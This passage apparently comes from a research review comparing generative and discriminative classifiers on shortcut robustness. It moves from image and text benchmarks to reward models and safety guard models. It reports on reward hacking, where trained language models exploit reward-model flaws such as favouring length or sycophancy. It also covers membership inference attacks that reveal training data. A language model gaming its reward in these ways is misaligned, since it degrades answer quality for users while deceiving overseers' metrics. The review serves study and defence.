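These checks make size an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule it out for images, because ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the diffusion models. The checks also don't test whether architecture explains the results. The diffusion models are U-Nets, a type of network designed to output images, and the study didn't train one to predict labels directly. Chen and colleagues had run such a control for adversarial attacks and found that a diffusion network trained only on labels lost its robustness, but that result may not hold for natural shifts. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues object in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that such evidence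 often doesn't separate the effect of classifier type from that of architecture, and that it comes largely from data other than text.

The diffusion models also had the advantage of a pretrained component, and the discriminative networks had nothing comparable. Each diffusion model worked on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels, with four numbers at each of 32 × 32 positions. According to the study's appendix, the autoencoder that compressed the images was pretrained on other data. "From scratch" therefore describes only the diffusion part of the image classifier.

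Li and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a simple statistical method. They fitted it to each training set separately. It summarises each 8 × 8 patch of the image with the four numbers that capture most of the variation among patches.

| Dataset | Pretrained autoencoder: ordinary / shifted | Principal components: ordinary / shifted |
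|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.8% / 79.4% | 93.8% / 61.7% |
| CelebA | 91.2% / 69.4% | 91.3% / 71.1% |
| Camelyon | 98.3% / 90.8% | 98.7% / 93.8% |

They conclude that the pretrained autoencoder had no consistent effect, since it did better on only one of the three datasets. The CelebA and Camelyon results answer the objection, because the generative classifiers did slightly better there without any outside data. On Waterbirds, removing the pretrained autoencoder lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.7 points. This reduced the generative classifier's lead over standard training from 47.2 points to 29.5, so more than a third of its largest advantage depended on an encoder trained on other images.

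## Planted shortcuts, and a conflicting result on online comments

Waterbirds was the only one of Li and colleagues' five benchmarks with a deliberately added shortcut. Other researchers have planted shortcuts in images or text, so they knew exactly which cue a classifier should ignore. In two such studies, generative classifiers relied on the planted cue at least as much as discriminative ones. Kasa and colleagues, who ran one of these studies, also tested classifiers on the CivilComments benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion to Li and colleagues. Much of that disagreement may come from how the two groups weighted toxic and harmless comments.

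### Coloured digits and a blue patch

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model that has to generate the whole image avoids relying on a shortcut. They first used handwritten digits coloured red or green, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They mislabelled a random quarter of the images, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly would be only 75% accurate. Colour agreed with the label on 90% of the training images, but usually indicated the wrong class in the shifted test set.

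A discriminative network was 87.8% accurate on images like the training ones and 17.8% accurate on the shifted ones. Adding a variational autoencoder did not help. A network that shared its latent code with an autoencoder scored 13.2% on the shifted images, and a network trained on the latent codes of an already trained autoencoder scored 11.4%.

This test provides little evidence about generative modelling, because even the ideal classifier for the training distribution would fail it. When the digit and the colour disagree in training, the label is three times as likely to match the colour as the digit (0.25 × 0.90 against 0.75 × 0.10).

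Their second test had a more reliable core feature. The task was recognising blond hair in CelebA photographs, and the researchers put a small blue patch on 90% of the blond training images. This time they included a strictly generative classifier, with an autoencoder that models the images of each class. The table gives accuracy on three versions of the test set.

| Model | Patch on every blond image | No patches | Patch on every non-blond image |
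|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative network | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Network sharing its code with an autoencoder | 99.7% | 89.5% | 4.7% |
| Generative classifier | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 99.6% | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| Network trained without the shortcut | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

The last column is a harsh test, since in training a patch always meant blond hair. The middle column is fairer because one in ten blond training images had no patch, and the generative classifier was about 30 points less accurate there than the discriminative network. It also scored lowest in the first column, where the patch alone is enough to identify the right answer, so its autoencoders were probably poor classifiers in general. The result shows that modelling the whole image does not by itself prevent a classifier from depending on a shortcut, though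 a stronger generative model might do better.

### Isolating the shortcut in part of the code

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Chroma-VAE, relies on shortcuts often being simple. A blue patch takes little information to describe, yet it predicts the label well. When the researchers trained a decoder to redraw photographs from the hidden layer of a discriminative network, it reproduced the patch sharply but made the patched faces look much alike. The smaller they made the hidden layer, the more the network relied on the patch.

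Chroma-VAE divides an autoencoder's code into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The decoder receives both parts, but a classifier trained at the same time receives only z₁. Training minimises

loss = −[lower bound on log p(x) + λ log p(y|z₁)]

where λ sets the weight of the label. The label term draws the most compact predictive cue into z₁. The decoder still needs the rest of the image, so that information goes into z₂. The researchers then discard the first classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on z₂ alone.

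For the coloured digits, Chroma-VAE used a code of 32 numbers and assigned eight of them to z₁. Replacing z₂ with random noise and decoding the result produced various digits in the original colour, while replacing z₁ produced the original digit in either colour. On the shifted images, the classifier that used z₁ was 14.5% accurate and the one that used z₂ was 72.4% accurate, close to the 75% ceiling. A network trained on black-and-white digits reached only 65.6%, so removing colour cannot account for all of Chroma-VAE's score. The z₂ classifier was a nearest-neighbour method, which may have been less affected by the wrong labels.

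The next table gives average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it.

| Task (shortcut) | Discriminative network | Just Train Twice | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender) | 64.2% / 29.4% | 65.3% / 28.3% | 82.0% / 54.4% |
| Attractiveness (smiling) | 62.5% / 21.5% | 64.7% / 30.0% | 66.9% / 53.1% |
| Coat or dress (a digit in the same image) | 50.4% / 0.6% | 50.6% / 0.8% | 78.5% / 73.8% |
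| Pneumonia (traces of the X-ray machine) | 85.0% / 10.3% | 64.2% / 52.3% | 59.9% / 57.8% |

For the first three tasks, the researchers removed every training image in which the shortcut and the label disagreed, so nothing in the remaining data indicates which cue is intended. Chroma-VAE in effect assumes that the unwanted cue is the easiest to compress, so it would discard the core feature if that were easier to compress than the shortcut. Yang and colleagues also expect difficulty with shortcuts that contain much information, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

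On the chest X-rays, Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy was the highest of the three but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues blame the autoencoder, which modelled X-rays poorly and so lost some of the signs of pneumonia. Chroma-VAE's success is evidence that generative training can help separate a shortcut from other features. It is not evidence that a classifier based on p(x|y) will ignore the shortcut, because Chroma-VAE makes its final decision with a discriminative classifier.

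### Synthetic brain scans

Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) studied the question using synthetic brain scans in *Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?* Synthetic scans let researchers control the disease and the misleading cue separately. One tool makes them by deforming a template scan separately for the disease, the misleading cue and the differences between people.

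Kasa and colleagues cite the study as part of the basis for a growing belief that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. The study is an initial investigation, according to its subtitle.

### A matched comparison on simulated data

Kasa and colleagues simulated data with two equally common classes to separate the effect of classifier type from that of architecture. Each example had a core feature, between 2 and 64 noise features, and a shortcut that pointed to the right class 90% of the time. The discriminative classifier was a small neural network with 17,410 parameters, and the generative classifier was a density model called MADE with 18,440. Both used the same data, optimiser and stopping rule.

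MADE predicts the features one at a time, each from the class and the features before it:

p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|x₁, y) × p(x₃|x₁, x₂, y) × …

For each factor, the network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian. Bayes' rule then gives the class.

The discriminative network's decision boundary followed the core feature, while MADE's bent towards the majority examples. MADE failed when the researchers removed the shortcut from the test data. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every training set size. Adding noise features barely affected its accuracy but pushed MADE's close to chance. With 64 noise features, MADE had 42,372 parameters and the discriminative network had 25,346, so a lack of capacity does not explain MADE's failure. Two small transformers showed the same pattern.

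Kasa and colleagues attribute the effect of noise to the generative model having to account for every feature, much as irrelevant detail dominated the training of flow models. The noise has the same distribution in both classes, so it would cancel in Bayes' rule if the density model were perfect. An imperfect model makes small errors that add up. Suppose each noise feature has a variance of 1, and the model's estimates of its mean differ by δ between the classes. Each feature then adds a random error with standard deviation δ to the log-odds, and k features together add an error with standard deviation δ√k. With δ = 0.15 and k = 64, that is 1.2, large enough to often overturn odds of 3 to 1 (a log-odds of 1.1).

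More data should shrink these errors. If the model averaged each noise feature over 10,000 examples, δ would typically be about 0.02 and the combined error only 0.16. MADE therefore probably had too little data or fit the data badly.

MADE's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers made the core feature more informative. This is another sign of a bad fit, because the ideal answer, which is the same for both kinds of classifier, improves a great deal. The wiring may be the cause. In the standard MADE design, the first feature receives nothing from the hidden layers, because no features come before it. The published parameter count implies that the class label enters only through those layers. If Kasa and colleagues kept the standard wiring and put the core feature first, as their notation does, MADE could not have learned that the core feature differs between the classes. This is a conjecture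 about the implementation, and it would not explain the similar result with transformers.

### Why the two simulations disagree

Li and colleagues had found the opposite in simulated data, where linear discriminant analysis (LDA) largely ignored a shortcut that logistic regression used. The two set-ups differ in several ways that matter. Li and colleagues used about 1,000 noise features and often only a few dozen examples, which let logistic regression memorise the examples that contradicted the shortcut. Kasa and colleagues used at most 66 features, which makes this kind of memorising harder. LDA is also a rigid model built from a few statistics calculated directly from the data, whereas MADE learns a flexible function by gradient descent and can go wrong in many more ways.

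Kasa and colleagues chose MADE partly because they considered LDA's advantage unfair, since LDA assumes Gaussian data and the simulated data were largely Gaussian. A simulation in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (Makroo, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) supports this objection. It compared LDA and logistic regression on data without a shortcut. LDA needed fewer examples when the data were clean, but logistic regression was usually more accurate when the researchers replaced some training examples with extreme values, because a few outliers badly distorted LDA's covariance estimate.

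The amount of data also matters for real text. Ng and Jordan had described a pattern in which simple generative classifiers do better than discriminative ones with little data but have a higher error once data are plentiful. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers from scratch to see whether they follow the same pattern. According to Makroo and colleagues, the 2025 paper recommends fully generative models when data are scarce, but found that the smallest autoregressive ones performed close to chance.

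### Film reviews in two styles

Kasa and colleagues next planted a shortcut in text. They took film reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset of positive and negative sentences, and had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite them in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random.

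The discriminative classifier was BERT. The generative one was GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, which the researchers trained with the label placed before each review. To classify a review, they compared the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to it after each label.

With the 90% shortcut, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. GPT-2 did worse than BERT at every shortcut strength and model size, and the gap widened as the shortcut became stronger. General difficulty with Shakespearean English would not produce this pattern, because it would hurt positive and negative reviews alike.

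Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. This is hard to reconcile with randomly assigned styles. If the four combinations of label and style are about equally common, a model that gets one of them entirely wrong cannot exceed 75%. A classifier that used only style would score exactly 90% on reviews that follow the training pattern, so the overall figure probably comes from such reviews. GPT-2 may have learned little except the style. BERT also relied on it heavily, since 27% is well below chance.

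BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in how they classify. Kasa and colleagues therefore treat this comparison as evidence about common language models rather than proof that the generative objective caused the failure.

### The conflicting result on CivilComments

Kasa and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on CivilComments and also fine-tuned pretrained ones. Two of their designs, a GPT-2 model and a masked language model (which learns to fill in missing words), are "pseudo-generative", meaning that they learn to predict both the text and a label placed after it. These models classify in one pass by predicting the label from the text, so their decision uses p(y|x), as a discriminative classifier's does.

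The table gives average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it.

| Model | Small (3 million parameters) | Medium (30 million) | Large (120 million) | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6% / 38.1% | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% | 93.0% / 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before text (generative) | 88.6% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% | 88.3% / 32.8% |
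| GPT-2, label after text | 89.3% / 3.8% | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% | 92.5% / 40.6% |
| Masked model, label after text | 88.6% / 0.0% | 92.3% / 48.3% | 92.1% / 44.2% | 92.5% / 50.0% |

The generative classifier had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. A pseudo-generative model did best, except among the small models. The two GPT-2 rows are the most closely matched, since the models share an architecture and differ in where the label goes and how the researchers read out the answer. Putting the label after the text gave higher worst-group accuracy every time, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

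Li and colleagues had made almost the same comparison and found the opposite. The next table compares their results with those of Kasa and colleagues' medium and large models. All of these models were trained from scratch, and Li and colleagues' generative model had 42 million parameters.

| Classifier | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues, medium | Kasa and colleagues, large |
|---|---|---|---|
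| Label before text (generative) | 79.8% / 61.4% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% |
| Label after text | 91.7% / 35.4% | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% |
| Discriminative encoder | 90.6% / 53.3% | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% |

### Always answering "not toxic"

The small generative model's 0.0% worst-group accuracy probably has little to do with demographics, although Kasa and colleagues describe it as complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. The small masked model also scores 0.0% on its worst group, and both models average 88.6%. A program that labelled every comment "not toxic" would also get these scores, because it would be right about every harmless comment and wrong about every toxic one, whichever group the comment mentioned. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted 238,523 harmless comments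 among the 269,038 in the training set, or 88.7%.

A third published figure agrees. Weighted F1, which Kasa and colleagues used to select their models, combines precision and recall for each class and weights the classes by how common they are. If a fraction q of comments is harmless, always answering "not toxic" gives

weighted F1 = 2q² / (1 + q)

With q at 88.65%, this comes to 0.833, the score both small models got. They therefore almost certainly labelled everything or nearly everything harmless. One of them is not strictly a generative classifier, so the failure is not specific to that kind of model.

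Rarity also seems to affect less extreme results on this dataset. According to the counts in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 31% of training comments that mention Black people are toxic, as are 28% of those that mention white people and 15% of those that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier that relied too much on these mentions would call harmless comments toxic rather than miss more of the toxic ones.

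Yet missed toxic comments are a large part of the problem. The benchmark's paper, *WILDS* (2020), reports that a standard classifier was only 57.4% accurate on toxic comments that mention other religions, and less accurate on toxic comments overall than on harmless ones. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight in training produced a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, the same step raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.5%. They used identity labels to select these models but not to train them. Balancing the identity groups as well raised worst-group accuracy to 72.0%, so more than half of the improvement came from balancing toxic and harmless comments. Balancing the two classes by discarding harmless comments instead lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.2%.

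### Two ways of weighting the classes

The generative classifier that Li and colleagues trained has the opposite tendency and labels many harmless comments toxic. Its average accuracy is 79.8%, while always answering "not toxic" would score 88.6%. Even if it had missed every toxic comment, it would have had to mislabel about a tenth of the harmless ones to score that low. Because it caught at least 61.4% of toxic comments in every identity group, it must have mislabelled considerably more of the harmless ones than that.

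The two studies used different metrics to select their models. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which counts the toxic class as heavily as the much larger harmless one. The other study used weighted F1, which gives the harmless class almost eight times as much weight as the toxic class and so favours models that rarely label a comment toxic.

They may also have treated p(y), the frequency of each class, differently. Suppose a comment's wording is three times as likely among toxic comments as among harmless ones. If the classifier treats the classes as equally common, the odds are 3 to 1 that the comment is toxic. If it uses the true frequencies, 0.113 for toxic and 0.887 for harmless, the odds are 3 × 0.113 to 0.887, or about 1 to 2.6, and it labels the comment harmless.

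Li and colleagues' general rule includes p(y), the probability of each label, but their formula for text compares only p(x|y), the probability of the text given the label. If they left p(y) out, their generative classifier had class balancing built in and their standard discriminative one did not. Kasa and colleagues say they assume equally common classes, but their formula adds the log-probabilities of the label and the text, which would bring p(y) back in. A small model that always answers "not toxic" fits the formula better than the stated assumption, because a model that had learned almost nothing would not be expected to favor either label if both were treated as equally common.

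The two studies may disagree largely because one generative classifier labelled comments toxic much more readily than the other. This is an inference from the published figures and formulas, and neither study tested it. Li and colleagues' results offer some support. Retraining their discriminative classifier on class-balanced data raised its worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 58.1%, more than half the way to the generative classifier's 61.4%, and left its average accuracy at 90.1%.

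Class weighting probably does not explain everything. Kasa and colleagues' medium and large generative models scored lower than BERT on both average and worst-group accuracy. Labelling more comments toxic usually raises one of these and lowers the other, so a model that scores lower on both is probably a weaker classifier. Class weighting also does not explain why placing the label after the text helped in one study and not in the other.

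Smaller differences also complicate the comparison. Kasa and colleagues trained each text model with a single random seed, and Idrissi and colleagues found that BERT's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points over five runs. Kasa and colleagues' list of identities includes Jewish people in place of the benchmark's "other religions". Their pretrained BERT reached 44.8% on its worst group, compared with 61.3% for Idrissi and colleagues, who selected models by worst-group accuracy. That gap is larger than the one between BERT and the generative classifier at three of the four sizes.

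Researchers could test how much the weighting matters by adding a constant to each trained model's score for "toxic", varying the constant, and plotting worst-group accuracy against average accuracy. If the generative classifier still had higher worst-group accuracy at the same average accuracy, class weighting could not be the reason. Training both kinds of classifier with the same class weights would also be a fair test. The result would bear on Li and colleagues' claim of effective robustness on CivilComments, because a change in weighting could lift a model above the discriminative trend without improving the features it uses.

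### What a generative classifier reveals about its training data

Generative text classifiers also pose a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone who can query a model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. This matters when the texts are sensitive, such as medical notes or private messages. Makroo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the CivilComments study, tested such attacks on text classifiers trained from scratch on public datasets.

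The table gives each of two attacks' AUROC, averaged over the datasets. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Both attacks use the model's label probabilities and the true label. The first checks how much probability the model gives the true label, and the second trains a separate program to recognise training examples.

| Classifier | Probability of the true label | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|
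| Discriminative | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Generative, autoregressive | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Generative, diffusion | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Masked model | 0.55 | 0.56 |

A generative classifier has more to reveal because its score for each label has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

A model that has memorised a text gives it an unusually high p(x), which a discriminative classifier never estimates. Converting the scores into label probabilities cancels p(x), so Makroo and colleagues advise companies not to release the raw scores. Attacks that used raw scores worked better on every kind of model. But the figures in the table come from attacks that used only the probabilities, so withholding the raw scores reduces the leak but does not stop it.

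The position of the label mattered here too. In a comparison of large models, the trained attack had an AUROC of 0.77 against the autoregressive model with the label before the text. With the label after the text and a one-pass answer, the AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. Scoring the whole text with each possible label instead raised the AUROC against the label-after model to 0.95. That model had therefore memorised a great deal, but the attack could detect little of it from one-pass answers.

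Kasa and colleagues cite this memorisation as a reason to doubt that generative classifiers are immune to shortcuts. But it is weak evidence of shortcut use, because an attack can show that a model has memorised a comment without showing which words made the model classify it as toxic.

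## Reward models: scoring answers by likelihood or by a trained output

Reward models score a language model's answers, and they usually learn to do so from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A shortcut makes a classifier mislabel some inputs, but a reward model can also pass its shortcut on to the language model. If people mostly preferred the longer and more confident answer, the reward model may learn to score length and confidence instead of correctness, and the language model will then learn to write long, confident answers.

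Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list length and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) among the cues that reward models often exploit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explains that these are shortcuts because the link between length and preference could change with different labellers or writers, while the link between an answer's relevant content and its quality should not. Researchers were still proposing remedies for length and style cues in 2026 (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*).

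*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a small test with a planted shortcut. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belonged to the same category. If the four were always fruits in training, the rule "not a fruit" always gave the right answer. Reward models trained this way often did no better than chance on other categories.

### Searching for high scores

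Training a language model against a reward model combines distribution shift with something like an adversarial attack. The language model's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on and towards those it scores too highly. Adversarial changes to a photograph usually have to be small, but a language model can produce any text.

Even a simple search can find rare mistakes. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of answers contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others. With 100 answers, the chance that at least one has the flaw, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 400 answers it is 98%, so a reward model that is right about 99% of answers can still pick a bad one almost every time.

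A reward model's score can keep rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. One test of a reward model's robustness is therefore how long quality keeps rising with the score.

### Two formulas for a reward

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output for the score. The network reads a prompt q and an answer a and summarises them in a list of numbers h(q, a), called the hidden representation. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with learned weights u:

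r_explicit(q, a) = u · h(q, a)

An implicit reward model has no added output. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that any language model defines a reward through the probabilities it gives to answers:

r_implicit(q, a) = β ln [π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q)]

Here π(a|q) is the probability of the whole answer under the trained model, π_ref(a|q) is its probability under a reference model, normally the same model before training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to train a language model on preference pairs without first building a separate reward model.

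Both kinds of reward model can learn from the same pairs with the same loss,

loss = −ln σ(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻))

where a⁺ is the preferred answer, a⁻ is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference in reward into a probability.

The implicit reward looks much like a generative classifier's score, since it compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. If π described the answers people consider good and π_ref described answers in general, Bayes' rule would give

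π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q) = p(good|q, a) / p(good|q)

The denominator on the right is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the ratio would rank the answers by how likely they are to be good.

However, Li and colleagues tested generative classifiers that model the whole input given a label, while an implicit reward model uses no label and models only the answer given the prompt. It is also trained discriminatively. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so π can reach a low loss without modeling good answers well. The probability of preferred answers can even fall during training, as long as the probability of rejected answers falls further. Comparing the two reward models therefore tests the effect of scoring by likelihood, but not the effect of generative training.

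### Similar accuracy until the data change

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on three preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each reward model on new pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds were about equally good on new pairs from their own dataset, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments, but the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% on the other datasets. The differences were modest, as Lin and colleagues report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

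They then changed prompts and answers separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new answers, they kept the prompts and had a different language model write the answers. The implicit model did worse in both tests.

The gap also affected the language models trained on these rewards. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new answers for two further rounds of DPO, then measured how often the resulting model's answers beat GPT-4's, with a correction for length. The win rate rose from 10.1% before these rounds to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

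### Is writing a good answer harder than recognising one?

One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task, because it can give good answers a high reward only by raising their probability, which seems to require learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general.

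The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. But when Razin and colleagues had it write routes, it never produced a correct one. An implicit reward model can therefore rank answers without being a good model of correct ones. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio by which an answer's probability changes, not on how probable the answer is. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to two in a trillion gets a positive reward, although the model will almost never write it.

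### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to wording instead. They worked out how one training step on a pair of answers changes the reward of another answer. For an explicit model with fixed hidden representations, the change depends only on whether the other answer's representation is closer to that of the preferred answer or the rejected one. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so what the reward model learns about an answer also applies to paraphrases of it.

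In an implicit model, the change in reward also depends on which tokens the answers share. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of "yes" takes probability away from alternatives such as "certainly". Training on an answer can therefore lower the reward of another answer that means the same thing. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model does no better than guessing on tokens it has not seen in training. An explicit model can succeed on such tokens if its representations separate good answers from bad ones.

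An experiment demonstrated the effect with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit one was only about 2% accurate. Guessing would score 50%, so the implicit model had learned to rank the paraphrases the wrong way round. The test used only two paraphrases on each side, all a few words long, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how much it matters for ordinary answers.

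In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on either general chat or mathematics, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing again scores 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
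| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Computer code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
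| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Computer code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit model did better whenever the subject stayed the same and only the wording or language changed. But on chat it was already 10.6 points ahead before any change. Its accuracy then fell by an average of 8.7 points across the paraphrases and translations, while the implicit model's fell by 4.4. The explicit model was therefore more accurate on chat, but it lost more accuracy when the wording or language changed. Razin and colleagues argue that new answers from the same source already differ in wording from the training answers, which would explain the explicit model's initial lead.

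The mathematics results are stronger evidence. Both models scored about 97% on new problems from the training source, but the implicit model scored only 51.5% on RewardBench's problems. Razin and colleagues classify this as a change of wording, though the two sets of problems probably differ in other ways too.

When the subject changed between training and testing, the implicit model often did better. Its biggest win, by 22 points, came after training on chat, on the same RewardBench problems where it had its biggest loss after training on different data. Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain these wins, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause open.

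They did rule out two other explanations for why the implicit reward model performed worse. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained the explicit model on the representations of every token in the answer instead of only the last. The overall pattern resembles Kasa and colleagues' results on CivilComments, where predicting a label after one pass through the text usually worked better than scoring the text under each label.

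### Keeping a text-generation loss

Learning to generate text can still help if the reward comes from a trained output. An explicit reward model starts with random weights in its new output, and training them can damage the useful representations the language model already had. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original text output as well and training both outputs together:

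loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

Both outputs share the same hidden representation, and α sets the balance between them. In the version that worked best overall, the text-generation loss trains the model to give the preferred answer a high probability. After training, only the reward output scores answers.

The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter model. The first accuracy column covers new pairs from the training source, and the other two cover unfamiliar datasets.

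| Training pairs | Method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Three reward models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Three reward models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

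The text-generation loss helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. With 40,000 training pairs, it outperformed standard training with 400,000 pairs on both unfamiliar datasets. Li and colleagues had found no benefit when a text classifier trained from scratch also learned p(x). The results may differ because Yang and colleagues started from pretrained models, so their extra loss had good representations to preserve.

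They also tested over-optimisation. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model to provide the "true" quality scores. They also used it to label 20,000 pairs of answers for training the reward models under test, which then selected the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When there were more than about 150 answers to choose from, the true score stopped rising or fell for some of the standard methods, even though the scores those methods assigned kept rising. For the 7-billion-parameter models under test, the true score rose by about 1.5 with the text-generation loss and 0.5 without it.

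Reinforcement learning exploited the reward models more than best-of-n sampling did. The true score began to fall early in training with standard reward models but kept rising with the text-generation loss. This advantage persisted when Yang and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the preference labels.

These are the most direct results on robustness to search, but the judge was itself a reward model. If it also overrated long answers, for example, exploiting that flaw would look like an improvement. The experiments support keeping a text-generation loss to protect a discriminative model's features, but they don't test scoring by likelihood.

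### Reward models called "generative"

Many papers use the terms "generative reward model" and "generative verifier" for systems that are discriminative, not generative, classifiers. These systems prompt a language model to judge whether an answer is good and use the written judgement, or the probability of the word "Yes", as the score. They generate the verdict rather than the input, so they estimate p(y|x). Razin and colleagues tested reward models of this type and found results similar to those for explicit models, including better resistance than implicit models to changes of wording.

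Guard models, which are safety monitors that check prompts or answers for harmful content, have the same naming problem. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) calls a guard model "generative" if it writes its verdict as text, whether or not it reasons first.

### A generative classifier as a safety monitor

Nobody appears to have published a test of a true p(x|y) classifier as a reward model. Ng and colleagues come fairly close. They assume that hidden factors generate each text, some relevant to its quality and some spurious. They recover the relevant factors with variational inference, the method behind variational autoencoders. But they then train an ordinary reward model on those factors, much as Chroma-VAE ends with a discriminative classifier.

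There is a recent test of a p(x|y) classifier as a guard model. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. To judge a text, it hides some of the words and compares how well it can restore them under each label:

score = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

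A positive score means "unsafe". The guard scores an answer with the prompt as context. By default, it hides 15% of the words, three times for each label.

LLaDA-Guard's training loss combines a classification loss on the score with a term that rewards restoring the text under its correct label. The model is therefore a hybrid, like the flow models that needed a classification loss to become accurate on CIFAR-10.

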